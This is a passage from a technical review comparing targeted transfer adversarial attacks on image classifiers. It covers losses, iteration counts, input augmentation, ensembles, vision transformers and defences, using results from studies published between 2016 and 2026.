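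The 2020 paper gives two more reasons against short runs. They can misrank attacks that are still improving, and a real attacker has no reason to stop after 20 rounds.

The table gives the targeted transfer rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on the 1,000 competition images, with the official targets and ε = 16.

| Loss | 20 rounds | 100 rounds | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
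| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses are within 3 points of each other after 20 rounds, but the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points after 300. A researcher who stopped at 20 rounds would have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters.

### Why does cross-entropy stall?

Write z_j for the logit of class j and p_j for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for the target class t is J = −log p_t, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is:

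∂J/∂z_t = p_t − 1

When the source model gives the target class a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target logit is −0.5. At 0.99 it is −0.01, and at 0.9999 it is −0.0001. The gradient nearly vanishes once the source model is confident, even if other models still give the target a low probability. The logit loss is −z_t, so its derivative is always −1, and the attack can keep raising the target logit z_t.

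This explanation is incomplete, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Making the whole gradient a hundred times smaller would not change a single step, unless the numbers became too small for the computer to handle accurately. The direction of the gradient must matter too. Written out in full, the cross-entropy gradient is:

∇J = (1 − p_t) · ( Σ q_j ∇z_j − ∇z_t )

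The sum runs over all classes except t, and q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t) is class j's share of the remaining probability. Part of each cross-entropy step therefore pushes down the other classes that the source model scores highest, which may not be the ones the victim model scores highest. The logit loss only pushes the target up. Zhao and colleagues also tried the C&W loss, which pushes down the highest-scoring other class, and it did consistently worse than the plain logit loss. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target.

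### Did the 2016 attack stop too early?

Stopping early cannot explain the 2016 result. Liu and colleagues ran their attack for 100 rounds, until the loss had converged, and their mean targeted transfer rate was still 1.55%. The 2020 attack passed 20% on its best pair in only 20 rounds, with smaller changes to the image.

Two of the pairs appear in both studies, which allows a closer comparison.

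| Pair | 2016: cross-entropy, 100 rounds | 2020: cross-entropy, 20 rounds | 2020: cross-entropy, 100 rounds | 2020: logit, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 1% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 11.2% |

The targeted transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 rose from 1% to 27% with the same loss and number of rounds. The 2016 figure comes from one hit in 100 images, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only 5.4%. The distant, hand-picked targets used in 2016 were probably harder to reach, but random targets would have at most about tripled the rate. The studies also used different photographs and different trained copies of the networks, but neither difference seems likely to explain the rest of the increase.

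The two studies agree on transfer in the other direction, from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. Attacks using cross-entropy loss almost never made ResNet-50 predict the target class, no matter how long they ran.

The convergence of the 2016 attack shows only that the cross-entropy loss had almost nothing left to reduce on the source model. An attack using the logit loss can still make progress at that point, so Liu and colleagues might have found more transfer with a different loss. More rounds of the same attack would probably have added little.

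### Random resizing and padding

All the rates from 2020 in these tables come from attacks that combine momentum with two other additions. One smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels. The other resizes the image by a random amount and pads it at a random position before computing the gradient:

x′(k+1) = x′(k) − α · sign( ∇J( T(x′(k)), t ) )

T is the random transformation, which the attack draws afresh in each round and applies with a set probability. This procedure favors changes that raise the target's probability at many sizes and positions over changes that do so only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. Changes that work at many sizes and positions are also more likely to work on another network.

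Zhao and colleagues tested the three additions separately. Random resizing and padding alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or smoothing alone barely changed the basic attack's poor rate. All three together worked best. Zhao and colleagues think momentum only steadies the attack's direction, whereas random transformations make the direction depend less on the source model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about untargeted attacks. They compared five augmentation methods using the same number of altered copies per round, and resizing and padding, the oldest of the five, transferred best in every test.

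Attacks without augmentation have also had near-zero targeted rates in other studies. The ten-round momentum attack of Inkawhich and colleagues had a targeted rate of 2.2% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, while Zhao and colleagues reached 13.1% for the same pair with all three additions and 20 rounds. The winning 2017 attack, which used momentum but no augmentation, stayed at 0.5% on NASNet even when Sharma and colleagues ran it for 1,000 rounds.

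The evidence on smoothing is less clear. It did little by itself in the 2020 tests, but Sharma and colleagues had earlier used it to raise the rate on NASNet to almost 30%. They attacked an ensemble of mostly adversarially trained networks and allowed changes twice as large, so smoothing may help only with some source models.

Augmentation hurt Sangxia Huang's targeted attack in 2017, probably because the contest's time limit allowed too few rounds. Huang also measured success on the networks under attack, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured it on other networks and could run the attack for as long as it kept improving. Extra rounds therefore help more with augmentation than without it, which explains why the argument for more rounds holds for the 2020 attack but not for the 2016 one.

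### Some pairs of models stay low

The 72.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is the highest of 12 rates. Each cell below gives the targeted rate after 300 rounds, first with cross-entropy and then with the logit loss.

| Source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 42.6 / 72.5 | 30.4 / 62.7 | 4.1 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.4 / 43.7 | – | 10.9 / 38.7 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
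| VGG-16 | 0.6 / 11.2 | 0.1 / 13.2 | – | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| Inception v3 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 3.7 | – |

The mean is 9.9% for cross-entropy and 22.7% for the logit loss, but four of the twelve pairs account for most of both means. In the other eight, the logit loss reached at most 13.2% and cross-entropy at most 4.1%, which is about the same as the highest rate for any pair in 2016. A researcher who tested only VGG-16 and Inception v3 in 2020 could have used the best attack in the study and still reported that targeted transfer hardly occurs.

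Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are good sources because of their skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers. Skip connections alone cannot be enough, since three of the five networks in the 2016 experiment were ResNets. They point to Inception v3's unusually elaborate design as a possible reason for its very low rates, but leave the question for later work.

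Later attacks did much better on the difficult pairs. Zeng and colleagues examined which parts of an adversarial image a network relies on to recognise the target class. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 had concentrated the features of a marmoset in one part of a photograph, while ResNet-50 relied on a different part. Their "everywhere" attack therefore tries to put the target's features throughout the image. It divides the image into 16 blocks and, in each round, picks nine at random and attacks each one on a blank background, together with the whole image.

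With VGG-16 as the source and cross-entropy as the loss, this raised the rate on ResNet-50 from 0.3% to 16.4% and on DenseNet-121 from 0.5% to 15.1%. The models, images, targets and number of rounds were the same. Each round processed ten images instead of one, so the new attack needed roughly ten times the computation. But the old attack had converged, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

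Zeng and colleagues also measured how much of the area a victim relies on was covered by the area VGG-16 relies on. Over 200 images, average coverage rose from 38% to about 64% for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and from 25% to 50% for Inception v3. But the targeted rate on Inception v3 rose only from zero to 1.8%, so mismatched areas explain at most part of its low rates.

Targeted attacks can still transfer to Inception v3. In the same study, with ResNet-50 as the source model, the logit attack made Inception v3 predict the target class for 9.1% of the images. The study's feature-mixing attack, clean feature mixup (CFM), succeeded on 41.4%, and CFM combined with the everywhere attack succeeded on 55.3%.

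Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that different networks recognise a target class by some of the same features. They started from random noise instead of a photograph and removed the limit on the size of the change. When they made images on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, DenseNet-121 classified them as the randomly chosen target 84% of the time and VGG-16 did so 74% of the time. People could also partly recognise the target in the pictures. These rates are not comparable with those at ε = 16, but they show that an attack on one network can find features that others also associate with the target, so a lack of shared features does not explain the near-zero rate.

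### Does the victim have to resemble the source models?

Ensembles make targeted transfer much easier when they include models closely related to the victim. Zhao and colleagues used three ResNets and three networks from the Inception family. They held out each network in turn as the victim and crafted the attack on the other five, so the source models always included two from the victim's own family.

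| Loss | Mean rate, 20 rounds | Mean rate, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Po+Trip | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

Inception v3, which had seemed hard to reach, output the target for 85% of the images after 100 iterations of the cross-entropy attack. By then the choice of loss made almost no difference, because every attack was close to its maximum success rate. In the same table, Po+Trip beats cross-entropy by 5 points after 20 iterations but trails it by 3 after 100, which is an example of the misleading comparisons the paper warns about.

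When they instead used four unrelated architectures and held out one at a time, the logit loss did far better than the other two losses. Inception v3 was again the hardest model to attack. In 2016, Liu and colleagues had also found that attacks transferred better between related models, with higher success rates on held-out ResNets than on VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

A strong attack can succeed even when the ensemble contains no model similar to the target model. In another test, Zhao and colleagues attacked an ensemble of four ResNets with the logit loss, using ten target classes, and tested the resulting images on VGG-16. It output the target class for 97.7% of the images at ε = 16 and 87.0% at ε = 8. With one ResNet as the source, the rates were 72.5% and 46.8%. The ensemble attack of 2016 had reached only 24% on VGG-16, although its changes to the image were about twice as large as ε = 16 allows.

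A shared architecture does not guarantee transfer either, because how the networks were trained can matter more. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. At ε = 4, images made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one at most 2.2% of the time. In the other direction, the highest rate was 6.4%.

Very light adversarial training can make a network a better source for targeted transfer attacks. When Zeng and colleagues replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with a slightly robust one, the logit attack's targeted success rate on Swin, a vision transformer, rose from 13.4% to 23.2%.

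### The 2026 benchmark

The early studies tested only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Vision transformers instead divide the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another, so they are a harder test of whether targeted attacks transfer between different designs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues included four of them in their February 2026 benchmark. They ran each targeted attack for 300 rounds on the 1,000 competition images, with the official targets and ε = 16. The source was usually ResNet-50, and the victims were three other convolutional networks, the four transformers and five defences.

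Their published averages include the source model and the defences, so they are not average transfer rates. The last column below gives the mean over only the seven ordinary victims, including three not shown in the table.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 7.7% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
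| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 54.0% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

The comparison between Po+Trip and L2T is the clearest evidence that a low rate can result from the attack used. Both attacks reached the target on ResNet-50 for every image, but L2T transferred 12 times as often to the same seven victim models. L2T transforms the image before computing the gradient and was designed for untargeted use. According to the benchmark's text, the everywhere attack ranks first and attacks designed for targeted use generally do better, but in the benchmark's table L2T is ahead on all seven ordinary victims.

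ViT, the hardest of the seven models for every attack in the table, output the target label for 41.5% of the L2T images. L2T, the best current attack built on a single convolutional network, therefore succeeds on this transformer about 27 times as often as the 2016 attack did on other convolutional networks.

More rounds without augmentation again achieved little. The benchmark's basic ensemble attack, which uses momentum, apparently had four convolutional networks as sources. It reached the target at least 98.9% of the time on three of them, but only 0 to 0.9% of the time on the four transformers, even after 300 rounds.

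Po+Trip and the logit attack also did much worse on VGG-16 than in 2020, when they reached 34.4% and 62.7% from the same source architecture. Po+Trip probably did worse partly because the benchmark by default adds only momentum to attacks of this kind, without random resizing and padding. The source network may also have been one of the newer, more resistant versions of ResNet-50, since the logit attack reached the target on it only 57% of the time.

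The number of rounds is also a poor measure of effort in such comparisons. Many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the image in each round, so two attacks that both run for 300 rounds may need very different amounts of computation. The benchmark paper advises researchers to report how much computation an attack uses.

### Defended victims

Except for OPS, no attack in the benchmark made the adversarially trained victim output the target for more than 0.3% of the images. OPS scored 45.2%, which is hard to believe because it scored only 13 to 34% on the seven ordinary victims. Untargeted attacks in the benchmark typically score 40 to 50% on the adversarially trained victim, so the researchers may have mistakenly counted every error as a success when they scored OPS on the defences.

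One older defence has largely failed. The benchmark includes a version of the denoiser that won the 2017 contest, and L2T reached the target on it 86.8% of the time. The winning targeted attack of 2017 never succeeded when Sharma and colleagues ran it against the original defence.

In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also reported high targeted success rates against defences that clean the image before classifying it. At ε = 16, an attack made using one cleaning method reached the target 62 to 97% of the time against eight others. However, the same ResNet-50 classified the cleaned images in every case, and the attacker had full access to it. The experiment therefore shows that attacks transfer between cleaning methods, but not that targets transfer between independently trained classifiers.

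### Near-zero rates in July 2026

In the same study, most attacks still had targeted rates near zero when tested on ordinary models. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used a standard ResNet-50 as the source, ε = 16, and 500 competition images that all the models classified correctly. They do not say how they chose the target classes.

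| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mean of three victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 73.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| BFA | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| P2FA | 64.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 61.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
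| OPS | 100.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% | 11.7% |

The study lists only ten rounds for attacks on classifiers, half the number that Zhao and colleagues had already criticised as too few, so its table may support the 2016 finding less than it seems to. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the attacks usually succeeded on the source model, so the low rates reflect poor transfer. That is true of projected gradient descent and OPS, but AWT and BFA missed the target on the source model for most of the images.

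The selection of attacks also matters. The test leaves out CFM, the everywhere attack and L2T, all of which did far better in the February benchmark. OPS, the best of the seven, is the only one that works by transforming the input.

Two of the seven attacks, BFA and OPS, also appear in the February benchmark, where they ran for 300 rounds from a ResNet-50. On Swin, BFA reached the target 4.6% of the time in the benchmark, compared with 0.4% in the other study, and OPS reached it 24.8% of the time, compared with 4.4%. The rates on ViT hardly differed, at 1.0% compared with 0.6% for BFA and 13.0% compared with 10.6% for OPS. The two studies may have used different versions of the networks, so the number of rounds is only one possible reason for the higher rates on Swin.
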